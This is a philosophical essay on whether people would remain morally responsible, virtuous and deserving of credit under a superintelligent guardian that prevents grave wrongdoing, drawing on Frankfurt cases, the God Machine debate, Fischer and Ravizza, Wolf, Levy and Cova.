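# Moral responsibility, virtue and credit under a superintelligence that would prevent wrongdoing

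## What is a counterfactual intervener, and how could a superintelligence be one?

A person is morally responsible for an act if others may fittingly praise or blame her for it. People usually think that someone who had no choice about an act deserves neither praise nor blame for it. In 1969 the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt challenged this view with an imaginary case. A man makes a choice for his own reasons, unaware that someone else is ready to force the same choice on him if he is about to choose differently. Frankfurt argued that the man is as responsible as anyone, even though he could not have chosen otherwise. Philosophers have disputed the case ever since, mostly because it bears on free will.

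A superintelligence, meaning an artificial intelligence far more capable than any human, might make Frankfurt's contrived arrangement an ordinary part of life. Suppose such a system, a guardian, left people alone unless one of them was about to do serious wrong, and then always prevented it. Murder would stop, but most people would notice no difference in themselves, because they were not going to murder anyone. If they could not have failed to act well, would they still be responsible for doing so, and would they be virtuous or deserve any credit? Philosophers have come closest to these questions in a dispute about the God Machine, an imaginary computer that Julian Savulescu and Ingmar Persson described in 2012.

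### Jones and Black

Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, attacked the principle of alternative possibilities (PAP), which says that a person is morally responsible for what she did only if she could have done otherwise. He remarked that practically nobody questioned the principle and that some philosophers took it to be an a priori truth. Everyday excuses seem to rest on it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020), Kurt steals John's lunch. We blame Kurt, but we wouldn't if a bully had coerced him or somebody had brainwashed him. For PAP, an alternative has to be within the person's power. It is logically possible for a skydiver who has just left the plane to hang in mid-air, but she has no power to do so.

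Coercion and hypnosis leave a person no alternative, and they also cause him to act as he does. Frankfurt's idea was to separate these two effects by describing circumstances that leave someone no alternative but play no part in causing what he does.

A man called Black wants Jones to perform a certain action. Black will go to considerable lengths to get his way, but he would rather keep his involvement hidden, so he waits until Jones is about to decide. Black is an excellent judge of such moments, and Frankfurt suggests in a footnote how he could be. Jones has often faced the same two options, A and B, and his face has always twitched when he was about to decide on A and never when he was about to decide on B. Later sections call the twitch a prior sign, an indication of an upcoming choice that an intervener can use to determine whether to act. The twitch comes before the decision and is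 not part of it.

If Black wants B and sees the twitch, he will step in and make sure that Jones decides on B and does it. Black might make a terrible threat, give Jones a potion, hypnotise him, or manipulate his brain directly. Frankfurt deliberately left the method open so that readers could pick whichever one would leave Jones unable to do otherwise, on their own theory of what "could have done otherwise" means.

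Jones does not twitch. He decides on B for his own reasons and carries it out, so Black does nothing. Frankfurt held that Jones is exactly as responsible as he would have been without Black, and deserves as much praise if the act was good, because Black's readiness to interfere had no influence on what Jones did.

A counterfactual intervener, such as Black in Frankfurt's example, is someone or something that would have changed a person's choice or act had it been about to go the other way, but in fact does nothing. In a Frankfurt case, an example built around such an intervener, the person cannot avoid the choice but still makes it for her own reasons. Frankfurt allowed that a machine programmed to do what Black does could take his place, or even natural forces with no will behind them. In John Martin Fischer's 1982 version, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Black is a neurosurgeon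 who leaves a device in Jones's brain while removing a tumour. A computer tracks Jones's voting intentions through the device. If Jones leaned towards the Democrat, the computer would make him decide on the Republican and vote accordingly. Jones decides on the Republican by himself, so the computer only monitors him.

Interveners also appear in ordinary life. Fischer and Mark Ravizza describe a learner driver, Sally, in a car with dual controls. She steers right, as her instructor wants. If she had shown any inclination to go another way, the instructor would have taken over and steered the car right. The car would have gone right whatever Sally did, but she is the one who steered it. Unlike Black, who could have controlled Jones's mind, the instructor could control only the car, so Sally could still have decided to turn left and tried to do so.

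### The God Machine

The God Machine came out of a debate over moral bioenhancement, the use of drugs or other biomedical means to make people more moral. Savulescu and Persson supported it. The bioethicist John Harris objected that it would threaten the freedom to fall, which he named after a line in Milton's *Paradise Lost*. He thought the ability to stand had no moral value without that freedom. Savulescu and Persson replied in *The Monist* with a story about a world where people have lost it. Their article, which Vagena (2018) translated into Greek as *Ηθική Ενίσχυση, Ελευθερία και το Μηχάνημα του Θεού*, sets the story in 2050.

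By then scientists can modify human embryos so that each neuron responds to light from outside and gives off a signal when it fires. A worldwide network, the successor to the mobile phone system, carries these signals to very fast computers. The most powerful of these computers, which teaches and develops itself, is the God Machine. It monitors everyone's thoughts, beliefs, desires and intentions, and can alter them within nanoseconds without anyone noticing.

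The machine intervenes only to prevent gross immorality, such as murder, torture and rape. It allows minor lies and infidelities and, according to the later account in Persson and Savulescu's *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (2016), petty theft and tax evasion. They restrict it in this way because they think interfering with freedom is bad in itself, so only preventing something worse can justify it. The two accounts do not quite agree on where the line falls. In the 2012 story, people disagree about whether the machine should also prevent adultery and cheating in exams, and the machine settles the matter by preventing only acts that would lead to prison. Tax evasion is such an act in many countries, but the 2016 account allows it.

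An intervention by the God Machine feels like a change of heart to the person whose mind it alters. If a man forms the intention to kill, the machine changes his mind, and he feels revulsion at the thought of killing an innocent person, which he attributes to a good moral education. In the 2016 version, the machine may instead make him forget the whole thing. People know that the machine exists and suspect that it intervenes, but nobody knows how often. It rarely does, because moral enhancement by biomedical and other means has made almost everyone altruistic and fair-minded. Some people who love freedom take extra courses to rid themselves of every evil intention, so that the machine never needs to change their minds.

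Persson and Savulescu begin with a case directly linked to Frankfurt's, in which a "freaky mechanism" in one person's brain would have made her decide to do the right thing had she been about to decide wrongly. The mechanism stays idle because she decides well unaided. The God Machine extends it to all of humanity. Persson and Savulescu do not count the machine as moral enhancement, since it improves nobody's motives and only removes an ability. It goes further than the law, which people can break if they are willing to risk punishment. Harris was not reassured, and in *Moral Blindness* (2016) he framed the dispute as partly about whether a true moral enhancement could deny people the very possibility of autonomously choosing to try to be good.

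Harris also asked who would regulate or review such a machine. Persson and Savulescu answered that an elected assembly could review it regularly and rule on borderline kinds of act. If a permitted wrong became common, for example, there would be more reason to prevent it. But the killing and torture of innocent, unconsenting people would stay on a black list permanently, and certain other kinds of act would stay on a white list. If members were deciding to take an item off either list, the machine would interfere with that decision. It would therefore intervene in legislation as well as violent crime, and legislators would be in Jones's position on those questions.

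No such system exists. Persson and Savulescu offer the God Machine as a thought experiment and do not expect it to become real in the foreseeable future, if ever. They use it to ask whether most people's aversion to the idea has any rational basis. Sparrow (2013), in *Better Living Through Chemistry*, doubts that such a fanciful case can teach us much about more mundane ways of changing behaviour. That objection is fair when the question is about policy, but weaker when the question is what responsibility requires, because a case used to answer that question must be coherent but need not be likely.

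### Decisions, acts and outcomes

To be a counterfactual intervener, a superintelligence needs some sign that a wrong is coming and a reliable way to act on that sign in time. It would not have to read minds. How early it acts, for example against a man who means to poison his brother, depends on its design.

A guardian over decisions would stop a man from ever deciding to poison his brother, though he might still be tempted. It would detect that he was about to make that decision, as Black watched for Jones's, and steer him to a different one. A guardian over acts would let him decide on murder, and perhaps even buy the poison, but would stop him from attempting it. His hand would not tip the bottle, or the cap would not open. A guardian over outcomes would let him attempt the murder. He could pour the poison and watch his brother drink it, but the brother would live because the guardian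 had an antidote ready. Control over bottles, vehicles and hospitals might be enough to protect the brother, but reliable control over the man's decisions would seem to require access to his brain.

An example from John Locke shows why the choice of design matters for responsibility. Someone carries a sleeping man into a room and locks the door. The man wakes, finds himself with someone he has longed to see, and gladly stays. Locke thought that the man stays voluntarily, although he is not free to leave. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes staying in the room from deciding to stay. The man could not have left, but he could have decided to leave and tried the door. A defender of PAP can therefore hold him responsible only for his decision, because he had no alternative to staying.

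A guardian over acts works like this kind of lock. Even if the principle of alternative possibilities (PAP) is true, it would not rule out holding people responsible for their decisions under such a guardian. Of the three guardians, only the one over decisions puts people in the same position as Jones in Frankfurt's example.

According to Persson and Savulescu, the God Machine intervenes either when it detects that someone is about to decide to commit a grave wrong or immediately after the decision. Both timings protect the potential victim equally well, but the difference matters for responsibility. If the machine acts just before the decision, nobody ever decides to commit murder, and a person who decides against it could not have decided otherwise. If it acts just after, some people do decide to commit murder, and they may well be to blame for that. Those who decide against it could have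 decided otherwise, even though the machine would have stepped in immediately afterwards.

The 2012 article leans towards the later timing. In its story, the machine intervenes only once someone has formed the intention to kill and the killing has become inevitable. According to a footnote in Vagena's translation, people remain free to choose to fall but cannot act on that choice. Sparrow describes a machine that prevents people from forming the desire to do serious wrong, which is earlier than either timing. A verdict on "the God Machine" may therefore not apply to every version of it.

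Late intervention has a drawback of its own. *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle* points out that someone who has lost only her freedom of action may keep her immoral motives and be unable to act on them. A society under a guardian that blocks only acts could therefore be peaceful even if many of its members still wanted to commit murder.

### How a guardian differs from Black

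Frankfurt wrote about one man, one choice and a secret. Jones has no idea that Black is there, so Black cannot figure in his reasons. Everyone would know about a guardian, and Young (2020), in *Objections to the God Machine Thought Experiment*, picks out this awareness as what separates the God Machine's world from ours. In our world, Young argues, people who abstain from gross wrongs deserve praise because they are aware that they could have acted otherwise. (Earlier in his paper Frankfurt did discuss a man who knows of a threat and acts without regard to it, but Black is the model that later writers took up.)

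Black also watches only one decision, and Jones has made other choices unsupervised in the past. Defenders of PAP usually appeal to such earlier choices. Martin Luther, for example, is supposed to have said that he could do no other than refuse to recant. They argue that he can still deserve praise, provided that the conscience that left him no alternative grew partly out of earlier choices he could have made differently. A permanent guardian, in place since a person's birth, would have supervised those earlier choices too, at least where grave wrong was in question. And because the guardian would be universal, there would be no unsupervised people to compare that person with.

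The remaining difference is that Black wants one particular thing done and leaves Jones no alternative, whereas a guardian closes off only a few options. A woman who gives up her Saturday to sit with a dying stranger could have stayed in bed, and no guardian would have intervened. She has every alternative that PAP could require, even though she could not have done something like murder him. So if guardians threaten credit at all, they threaten it mainly for refraining from grave wrongs and for fulfilling positive duties whose neglect would be a grave wrong, such as a lifeguard's duty to a drowning swimmer. People could still fail to be generous, patient or honest in everyday life.

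### Responsibility, virtue, moral worth and credit

Asking whether people would still be "good" under a guardian raises several questions, one of which is about responsibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy follows P. F. Strawson in taking a responsible person to be a proper object of attitudes such as respect, forgiveness, indignation and blame. People can be responsible for their acts, their omissions and the results of both. If Meghan puts salt in Sean's tea, she is responsible for ruining the tea and for the ruined tea that results. A lifeguard who watches with indifference as a swimmer drowns is responsible for failing to save the swimmer and for the death. A guardian over outcomes would prevent the death but would not change the lifeguard's indifference.

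Moral credit is the praise or esteem that a person deserves for an act, whether or not anyone gives it. Being responsible for an act is not enough to deserve credit for it. For example, people are responsible for tying their shoelaces but deserve no moral credit for doing so.

A right act has moral worth when the person does it for reasons that reflect well on her. Suppose two shoppers each hand in a lost purse, one because the owner will be worried and the other because he has noticed the camera. Both did the right thing, but only the first shopper's act has moral worth. Sparrow uses a similar distinction to argue against Savulescu and Persson that sedative gas can stop an assault, and a drug may fill someone with fellow feeling, without getting anyone to act for the right reasons.

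Virtue is a lasting disposition of character to feel, choose and act well, and a brave woman has it even while she sleeps. The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid insisted that having a good character is different from deserving credit. He replied to the saying that Cato was good because he could not be otherwise. Taken literally, he said, this praises Cato's constitution, which was no more Cato's own work than his existence was. If Reid is right, someone might have an admirable character and deserve no credit for the actions it produces. Someone may also earn credit without having the virtue, as when a habitual coward for once does something brave for good reasons.

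A guardian could therefore undermine some of these without affecting the others. A woman who never harms anyone because she cares about other people has the same reasons for her restraint whether or not a machine would stop her. If moral worth depends on reasons alone, her restraint keeps its worth even under a guardian over decisions. Whether she is responsible for it is a separate question, and PAP would suggest that she is not. Her neighbour refrains from murder only because he knows that the guardian would stop him. Under a guardian over acts, he could have decided to try, so he may well be responsible for deciding not to, but his restraint has no moral worth and earns him no credit.

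## Why would a person deserve credit for a choice that could not have gone wrong?

The principle of alternative possibilities (PAP) holds that people are not morally responsible for an act unless they could have done something else instead. If PAP is true, a woman who harms nobody because she cares about other people is not responsible for her restraint when a guardian would prevent her from deciding to do harm, so she cannot deserve credit for it. Frankfurt tried to refute PAP with his case of Jones and Black.

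### Subtracting Black

Frankfurt's argument has six steps.

1. If Black had not been there, Jones would have been responsible for doing B, and would have deserved praise for it if B was good.
2. Because Black is ready to step in, Jones cannot avoid deciding on B and doing it.
3. Black's readiness plays no part in bringing about what Jones does. Without Black, Jones would have done the same thing for the same reasons.
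4. A fact that plays no part in explaining why someone acted has no bearing on his responsibility for the act.
5. So Jones is exactly as responsible as he would have been without Black.
6. So a person can be responsible for something he could not have avoided doing, and PAP is false.

The argument depends mostly on steps 3 and 4. Frankfurt argued that if we took away whatever made the act unavoidable, the same thing would have happened for the same reasons. He saw no point in considering an act's unavoidability when we judge the person who did it, since it does not help us understand what made them act or what they might have done in other circumstances.

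If step 4 is right, it is puzzling that "I had no choice" is such a good excuse. According to Frankfurt, we take the speaker to be telling us why he acted. Suppose a shop assistant hands over the takings at gunpoint and says afterwards that he had no choice. We excuse him. Then we learn that he was the robber's accomplice, had always meant to hand over the money, and paid no attention to the gun. We no longer excuse him, even if the gun would have been enough to make him do it.

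Frankfurt therefore proposed a narrower principle, that a person is not responsible for what he did if he did it only because he could not have done otherwise. He considered leaving out "only" but kept it, because someone who acts partly because he has to and partly because he really wants to may well be responsible. Under a guardian, Frankfurt's principle would excuse very few people. It would apply to a man whom the guardian steers away from murder at the last moment, since he refrains only because he has no alternative, but not to the woman who refrains because she cares about other people.

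Frankfurt meant his conclusion to cover praise as well as blame, but he gave no example of a good act. Most well-known cases since then have involved a crime or a vote.

### A mechanism for deciding well

Persson and Savulescu apply Frankfurt's argument to good conduct by imagining a "freaky mechanism" that would force a person to decide rightly if she were about to decide wrongly. They first described it in their 2012 book *Unfit for the Future*. If she decides rightly on her own, the mechanism never acts, and they find it hard to see why it would make her any less praiseworthy. She decides for exactly the reasons that might move someone without the mechanism, and nobody doubts that such a person is praiseworthy. In their view, her praiseworthiness depends on the actual sequence, the events and reasons that led to her decision. They accept that she was not free to decide to act immorally,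 but they deny that this affects the praise she deserves.

Harris holds the opposite view. In 2011 he wrote, "There is no virtue in doing what you must," in a passage that Diéguez and Véliz quote and dispute in *Would Moral Enhancement Limit Freedom?* Frankfurt would agree with the line if it is about people who do something because they must. But if it is about people who do something for their own reasons when they would have had to do it anyway, it contradicts Frankfurt's argument, and Harris needs a further reason to believe it.

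One reason he offers is that, similarly, you would not be free to leave a room that you do not know is locked. Persson and Savulescu agree, but reply that you may still stay freely, because the lock plays no part in your deliberation. In a variation they add, you have no idea whether the door is locked and could get up to check, but don't bother because you want to stay anyway. They think it would be odd if whether you stay freely depended on something you freely chose not to find out. This variation is less persuasive against a defender of PAP, because it relies on your being able to check the door, and someone with the freaky mechanism may have no such alternative when she decides.

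Harris also complained that their view would refute the principle that "ought" implies "can". Persson and Savulescu deny this, because if you ought to stay in the room, you can stay, and it doesn't matter that you can't do anything else. In *Ability, Frankfurt Examples, and Obligation*, Haji and Hebert (2018) defend the more demanding view that an act can be morally required or prohibited only if the person is able, in her actual situation, both to do it and to do otherwise. On this view, what people do in Frankfurt cases is neither obligatory nor impermissible.

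If people can have a duty only when they are able to violate it, then nobody under a guardian over decisions would have a duty not to murder, since nobody could murder, and so nobody could earn credit for fulfilling that duty. This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks that credit is always for doing one's duty. But people also praise acts that no duty requires, such as giving up a Saturday for a dying stranger. And a man's love for his brother would be just as good a reason not to poison him, whether or not he still had a duty not to.

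### Refusing a bribe

If having alternatives doesn't make people responsible, something else must. Fischer (1982) wrote in *Responsibility and Control* that, in his version of Frankfurt's case, Jones's vote can count to his credit or discredit because it expresses something about his character. Fischer later developed this idea into a theory of control, much of it with Mark Ravizza.

Fischer (1999), in *Responsibility and Self-Expression*, distinguishes two kinds of control. A person has regulative control over what she does if she could do something else instead. She has guidance control if she directs her own behaviour as people do when they act freely, whether or not she has an alternative. Sally, the learner driver, had guidance control when she steered the car to the right, even though her instructor would not have let it go anywhere else. Fischer believes that responsibility requires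 only guidance control.

Guidance control requires that the process leading to the act respond suitably to reasons, and that the person see herself as the agent of what such processes produce. *Guidance control and the anti-akrasia chip* (Ovenden, 2018) explains both conditions before challenging the account with a counterexample. Fischer and Ravizza call the process a mechanism, and ordinary deliberation counts as one. In *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, a chapter of their 1998 book, they start from a weak requirement and then strengthen it. A mechanism is weakly responsive if there is at least one possible situation in which it operates, the person has sufficient reason to do something else, and she does it for that reason. This is too easy to satisfy, since a man who would spare his victim only if the victim were wearing a green hat would pass. The stronger requirement, moderate responsiveness,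 is that the person recognises reasons in a pattern that others can understand, including some moral reasons, and that the mechanism can react to at least some of them.

Suppose a developer offers a building inspector a large sum to approve a block of flats with dangerous wiring. The guardian classes taking the bribe as grave wrongdoing, because residents could die, and would make her decide to refuse if she were about to accept. She thinks about the families who would sleep there and turns the money down, so the guardian does nothing.

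She lacks regulative control over her decision because she could not have decided to take the bribe. To test whether she has guidance control, we vary her reasons and ask what her deliberation would have produced. If the police had asked her to accept the money so they could arrest the developer, she would have accepted it. Her deliberation therefore responds to reasons, and it is her own, so on Fischer and Ravizza's account she is responsible for refusing.

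The test is easier to pass under a guardian than under Black. Black would force Jones to do B however good the reasons against it, so to test Jones's deliberation we have to imagine that Black is absent, and a defender of PAP may object that this begs the question. We can test the inspector with the guardian present, because accepting the money to help the police would not be wrong and the guardian would allow it. We need to imagine that the guardian is absent only to find out how the inspector would respond to bad reasons, such as a much bigger bribe.

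Other inspectors could refuse the same bribe without earning the same credit. If the guardian had altered an inspector's brain to produce the refusal, it would not have come from his own deliberation. If another inspector had such a horror of handling money that he would have refused even the police, his refusal would not have responded to reasons. In both cases, the actual sequence that led to the refusal reduces the credit he earns.

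Fischer suggests that guidance control matters because a person who acts with it expresses herself, even if she makes no difference to what happens. He thinks that people who say responsibility requires alternatives want her to make such a difference, by bringing about one outcome when she could have brought about another. He asks us to imagine a sculptor who uses his own creativity to make a statue. If he hadn't made it, a friend who had discussed it with him would have made one exactly like it. The sculptor makes no difference to what kind of statue the world contains, but Fischer suggests that we still value his work because he has expressed himself in it. He values responsible action for a similar reason. A person's act adds a sentence to the story of her life, and its meaning depends partly on the rest of the story. The inspector's refusal would mean one thing if she had been taking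 small gifts for years and another if she had lost a friend in a fire.

Fischer recognises that self-expression cannot be the whole explanation, because someone acting under coercion or manipulation also adds to the story of his life. Guidance control has to be what separates him from people who are responsible.

Fischer also discusses a childhood memory of the philosopher Keith Wyma. When Wyma was four, he rode a bicycle without training wheels for the first time while his father ran alongside, ready to catch him. He stayed upright by himself, but wondered afterwards whether the triumph was his. Wyma decided that it was, because he could have wobbled enough to make his father steady him. Fischer agrees that it was, but thinks the reason is how Wyma pedalled and balanced, and that the possible wobble is irrelevant.

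Fischer seems right about what we would praise the boy for. But the boy's father guaranteed only that he would not fall. The boy could still have stopped pedalling, so the example is closer to a guardian that prevents wrong acts than to one that prevents wrong decisions. Fischer does not consider his arguments against regulative control decisive and allows that reasonable people can disagree.

### Praise without the power to do wrong

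Frankfurt and Fischer treat praise and blame alike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* notes that Susan Wolf and Dana Nelkin have questioned the widespread assumption that both require the same capacities. Wolf and Nelkin hold that we can blame a person only if she was able to do the right thing, but we can praise her even if she was unable to do the wrong thing.

Wolf's version, which she calls the Reason View, comes from her 1990 book *Freedom within Reason*. Fischer and Ravizza (1992) summarise and criticise it in *Responsibility, Freedom, and Reason*. Wolf holds that the freedom responsibility requires is the ability to do the right thing for the right reasons. Someone who does so has that ability, because she is using it. We should blame someone who does wrong only if she had that ability, and in that case she could have done otherwise.

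In one of Wolf's examples, a woman sees a boy drowning in the sea and jumps in to save him without deliberating. She understands the situation so well, and her moral commitment is so strong, that she could not have left him to drown. Wolf thinks she still deserves praise. But if kleptomania or a deprived childhood has left a man unable to do the right thing for the right reasons, Wolf thinks he is not responsible for the wrong he does. She also doubts that anyone has reason to want the power to act against every reason there is. She suggests that in extreme cases, such as extraordinary evil, having that power may be a sign of insanity.

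If Wolf is right, a guardian leaves credit intact because it takes away only the power to do wrong. The inspector could not have decided to take the bribe, but she was able to refuse it for the right reasons, and she did. A device that forced people to do evil, by contrast, would take away their ability to do right, which Wolf thinks they need to deserve blame.

Fischer and Ravizza's main objection is that blame does not require alternatives either. They compare two cases. In "Hero", Martha sees a child struggling in the water and rescues her. If Martha had considered not trying, irresistible guilt would have made her go in anyway, but she never considers it. In "Villain", Joe has decided to push a child off a pier. Max, who also wants the child dead, has secretly put a device in Joe's brain that would make him go through with it if he wavered. Joe pushes the child without wavering, and she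 drowns. Martha deserves praise and Joe deserves blame, although neither could have done otherwise.

They also think Wolf went wrong by generalising from her examples of blameless people to every wrong that a person could not have avoided. In her examples, the thing that undermines people's responsibility actually helps to cause what they do, as when a compulsion drives the kleptomaniac to steal. Joe's case is different, because the device would have undermined his responsibility only if Max had activated it.

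A defender of Wolf could say that Joe was still able to do the right thing. Wolf defines a person as able to do something if they have the skills and knowledge for it and nothing interferes with or prevents their use. Fischer and Ravizza conclude that Joe was unable to do the right thing, because the device would have stopped him. But nothing in fact interfered with Joe, and if only actual interference counts, he had the ability and is to blame for not using it. On this reading, though, the inspector was able to take the bribe, because the guardian did not interfere with her either.

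Fischer and Ravizza disagree with Wolf only about Joe. They agree with her that someone can deserve praise for a good act she could not have avoided, and this is all that is needed for the guardian's subjects to deserve credit. In *Alternative possibilities and asymmetry*, Mayr (2019) argues separately for a restricted asymmetry. He thinks that intuitions about particular cases are not enough to establish it, and argues on more systematic grounds that responsibility for praiseworthy acts cannot generally require that the person could have done otherwise. A defender of PAP would reject all these views and deny that Martha deserves praise.

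The encyclopedia also mentions that minor wrongs may reasonably earn blame, while minimally decent behaviour does not seem to be enough for praise. This difference does affect the inspector, because if turning down bribes is the least we expect of her, she may deserve only a little credit, though she would deserve just as little if there were no guardian.

### Can an idle intervener change what a person is able to do?

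Frankfurt assumed that Black makes no difference to Jones as long as Black does nothing. In *Frankfurt Enablers and Frankfurt Disablers*, Neil Levy challenges this assumption by reversing the example. His interveners stand ready to help someone do something, rather than to stop them as Black does. His best-known case is about a woman called Jillian.

Jillian is walking along a beach when she notices a child drowning. She swims well but has a pathological fear of deep water. She could try to rescue the child, and she believes she would succeed, but in fact panic would overcome her. Without her knowledge, a kind neurosurgeon has put a chip in her brain. If she decided to attempt the rescue, he would use it to calm her so that she could succeed. She decides not to try. The surgeon does nothing, and the child drowns.

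Jillian seems responsible for the child's death because she could have saved the child. Without the surgeon, she could not have done so and would not have been responsible for the death, though we might still think badly of her for not trying. So the surgeon appears to have given her, without intervening, a capacity on which her responsibility depends. Levy sees no principled reason to count such interveners when they would help and ignore them when they would hinder. He suspects that we ignore Black because we mistakenly think the mind is contained entirely inside the head. If the surroundings can partly determine a person's capacities, we are not entitled to assume that Jones still has the ones he needs to be responsible. Levy's objection undermines the claim that Jones is obviously as responsible as he would be without Black, though it does not establish that he has lost those capacities.

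Ishtiyaque Haji and Michael McKenna replied in 2011 that Jillian gains no such capacity, because an intervener gives or takes away a capacity only by actually intervening. Levy answered that capacities are dispositions and can depend on parts of the environment that are currently inactive. He seems to be right about at least some capacities. For example, a man who has lost his key can get into his house tonight if his neighbour has a spare, even if he never uses it.

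Cova's *Frankfurt-style cases User Manual* offers a reply that does not depend on denying this. Jillian is responsible for an omission, and what she omitted depends on what she could have done. With the surgeon there, she failed to save the child, whereas without him she would only have failed to try. Jones is responsible for a positive act, and closing off other acts does not change which one he performed. This supports giving credit to the inspector, who considered an offer and turned it down. It may not support giving credit to someone whose only achievement is never having killed anyone, because whether that counts as refraining may depend on whether she could have killed.

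Cova's main reply is that Frankfurt cases support two different arguments. The indirect one is Frankfurt's own, which begins with Jones in a world without Black and then claims that adding Black changes nothing. Levy objects to that claim. The direct argument leaves out the comparison. We consider Jones with Black present, find that he is responsible, note that he could not have done otherwise, and conclude that PAP is false. If Black did deprive Jones of some capacity, then Jones didn't need that capacity to be responsible.

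The direct argument relies on an intuition about an odd case, but PAP is intuitive too. Cova replies that people who accept PAP disagree so much about its meaning that there may be no single principle they all find obvious. He also thinks Frankfurt's narrower principle explains why PAP looks true. We rightly excuse people who acted only because they had no alternative, and it is easy to confuse this with excusing everyone who had no alternative.

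### How ordinary people judge Frankfurt cases

Experiments have tested whether people outside philosophy share the intuition. Cova describes one by Miller and Feltz (2011), who gave participants a story about a security guard, Mr Jones. Mr Green wants Mr Jones to steal Mrs Green's car at midnight and has had neuroscientists secretly put a device in Mr Jones's brain. At midnight the device will send impulses that are certain to make him decide to steal the car. At that moment he decides to steal it on his own, so the impulses have no effect. Participants tended to judge Mr Jones morally responsible, whether or not they thought he could have done otherwise.

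Cova gave the same story to 200 people. To be sure of testing PAP, he analysed only the 179 who said both that Mr Jones could not have avoided stealing the car and that he could not have done anything else at midnight. Of these, 163 (91%) judged Mr Jones morally responsible.

Levy's objection would still apply if participants had reached this judgement by imagining Mr Jones without Mr Green, so Cova asked them whether they had. Of the 82 who said they had, 94% held Mr Jones responsible, as did 89% of the 97 who said they had not, a difference that was not statistically significant. Two coders also read the explanations given by the 163 who held him responsible. They found that most mentioned his decision or that he had acted on his own, and there was no explanation that both coders classed as appealing to what he would have done without Mr Green. Most participants (87%) found the question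 of responsibility easy, and the whole questionnaire took an average of two and a quarter minutes.

These results are good evidence that most people will hold a thief responsible for a theft he could not have avoided, but neither experiment tested praise. People who hold the thief responsible may be less willing to give credit to an inspector who could not have taken a bribe. If Wolf is right, they have no reason to be, but her argument is not evidence about what people would say. Researchers could easily test this by describing the inspector with a guardian to some participants and without one to others, then asking both groups how much praise she deserves.

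The story differs from life under a guardian in other ways. Mr Jones does not know about the device, which threatens his control over only one decision. The device also acts, although its impulses arrive too late to have any effect.

### An intervener for life

Levy was not persuaded by the direct argument. He replied that intuitions have a source, and that our verdict on Jones may depend on the same mistaken picture of the mind. Cova and Naar, in *Do intuitions about Frankfurt-style cases rest on an internalist prejudice?*, trace the verdict to a distinction between two kinds of ability. A trained tennis player who is miles from a court and has no racquet keeps her general ability to serve, but she lacks the specific ability to serve here and now. Circumstances can easily remove a specific ability but usually leave the general one intact, much as a glass remains fragile when it is packed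 too well to break.

Cova and Naar argue that the abilities a person always needs to be responsible, such as the ability to respond to reasons, are mostly general. Jillian has them even without the surgeon. If she robbed an old lady further down the beach, her fear of deep water would not excuse her. The surgeon gives her only the specific ability to save this child. Likewise, Black takes from Jones only the specific ability to do otherwise on this occasion, and Jones keeps his ability to respond to reasons.

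A reviewer asked Cova and Naar about an intervener who accompanies someone for life. They respond with a story about Mary, who cannot swim. Her fairy godmother gives her a potion that would let her swim like a champion for an hour, but only if she drinks it that day. Mary doesn't drink it. She had the chance to swim, but she never had the general ability. Suppose her godmother had instead given her a necklace that would let her swim whenever she decided to, and Mary always wore it. Cova and Naar think we would then be more inclined to say that Mary can swim, even if she hates water and never goes in. They accept that a lifelong intervener could change a person's general abilities, but they say this doesn't affect ordinary Frankfurt cases, in which the intervener is around only briefly.

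It does matter for a guardian, which would resemble a necklace that took an ability away. Someone who had lived since birth under a guardian over decisions might lack even the general ability to decide to commit murder. That alone would not take away her ability to respond to reasons, which she would use every day, and which the inspector used when she thought about the families in the flats. If Wolf is right, losing the ability to do grave wrong would not reduce the credit she deserves. But a defender of PAP would have a stronger case against her than against Jones. Jones kept his general ability to do otherwise, which could be enough for someone who thinks responsibility requires alternatives of some kind. She might lack that ability where grave wrongs were concerned.

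## Could a guardian close off every wrong choice?

Frankfurt's argument requires someone who chooses for her own reasons and could not have chosen otherwise. Many defenders of the principle of alternative possibilities (PAP) reply that there is no such person. They argue that if she was responsible for her choice, she could have chosen otherwise, and that if she could not, something other than the idle intervener had already taken away her responsibility. If they are right, even a superintelligence could not ensure that people never make gravely wrong decisions while leaving them responsible for the decisions they make.

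A guardian that blocks only wrongful acts or their outcomes leaves wrong choices open. Locke's man in the locked room could still have decided to leave, which is why his case does not refute the principle of alternative possibilities (PAP). Under such a guardian, a building inspector who turns down a developer's bribe could still have decided to take it, so PAP allows her credit for her decision. Only a guardian that blocks wrong decisions might leave her unable to decide otherwise.

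### What a predictor can know

Frankfurt called Black an excellent judge of what Jones is about to decide, but Hunt points out in *Black the Libertarian* that even excellent judgement has to rest on some sign. Suppose the guardian watches the inspector's brain while the developer makes his offer, and sees a pattern of activity that has always come before an honest refusal. The guardian does not intervene, and she refuses. In the 1980s and 1990s, Robert Kane, David Widerker and Carl Ginet argued that any such sign leads to a dilemma. Either the pattern determines that she will refuse, or it leaves open whether she will. Hunt and Shabo (2013) set out this dilemma in *Frankfurt cases and the (in)significance of timing* and then try to answer it.

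If the pattern determines her refusal, then she cannot take the bribe once the pattern has appeared. But libertarians about free will will deny that she is responsible for refusing it. They hold that people are sometimes responsible for their choices, and that they could not be if earlier causes determined those choices. Frankfurt cannot simply assume that she is responsible, because libertarians dispute this.

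If the pattern doesn't guarantee that she will refuse, the libertarian will hold her responsible for refusing. But then she could have taken the bribe, because the guardian had seen the pattern and did not intervene, and nothing else would have stopped her.

A superintelligence would predict people far better than Black could, but it would face the same dilemma. If earlier causes determine the inspector's refusal, the guardian may forecast it perfectly, but the libertarian will object to the determinism that makes the forecast possible. If nothing determines it, even complete knowledge of her brain would yield only odds. Suppose the guardian steps in whenever the chance of a wrong decision is greater than one in a million, and a billion people each face a decision with a chance of exactly one in a million. About a thousand of them will decide wrongly, and each of the others could have done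 so too, however unlikely that was. A guardian that tolerated no chance at all would have to take over every undetermined decision in which a wrong choice was still possible.

The guardian could stop the thousand from doing what they had decided to do, and their victims would be just as safe, but for those thousand people it would be a guardian over acts.

Hunt thinks that God's foreknowledge would remove Jones's alternatives, which Black's judgement fails to do. If God infallibly believed before Jones was born that Jones would kill Smith, then arguably Jones cannot do otherwise, yet the belief does nothing to make him kill. Hunt accepts that many philosophers deny either that such a foreknower is possible or that it would remove alternatives. A superintelligence would not have this kind of knowledge and, like Black, would have to work out the future from the present.

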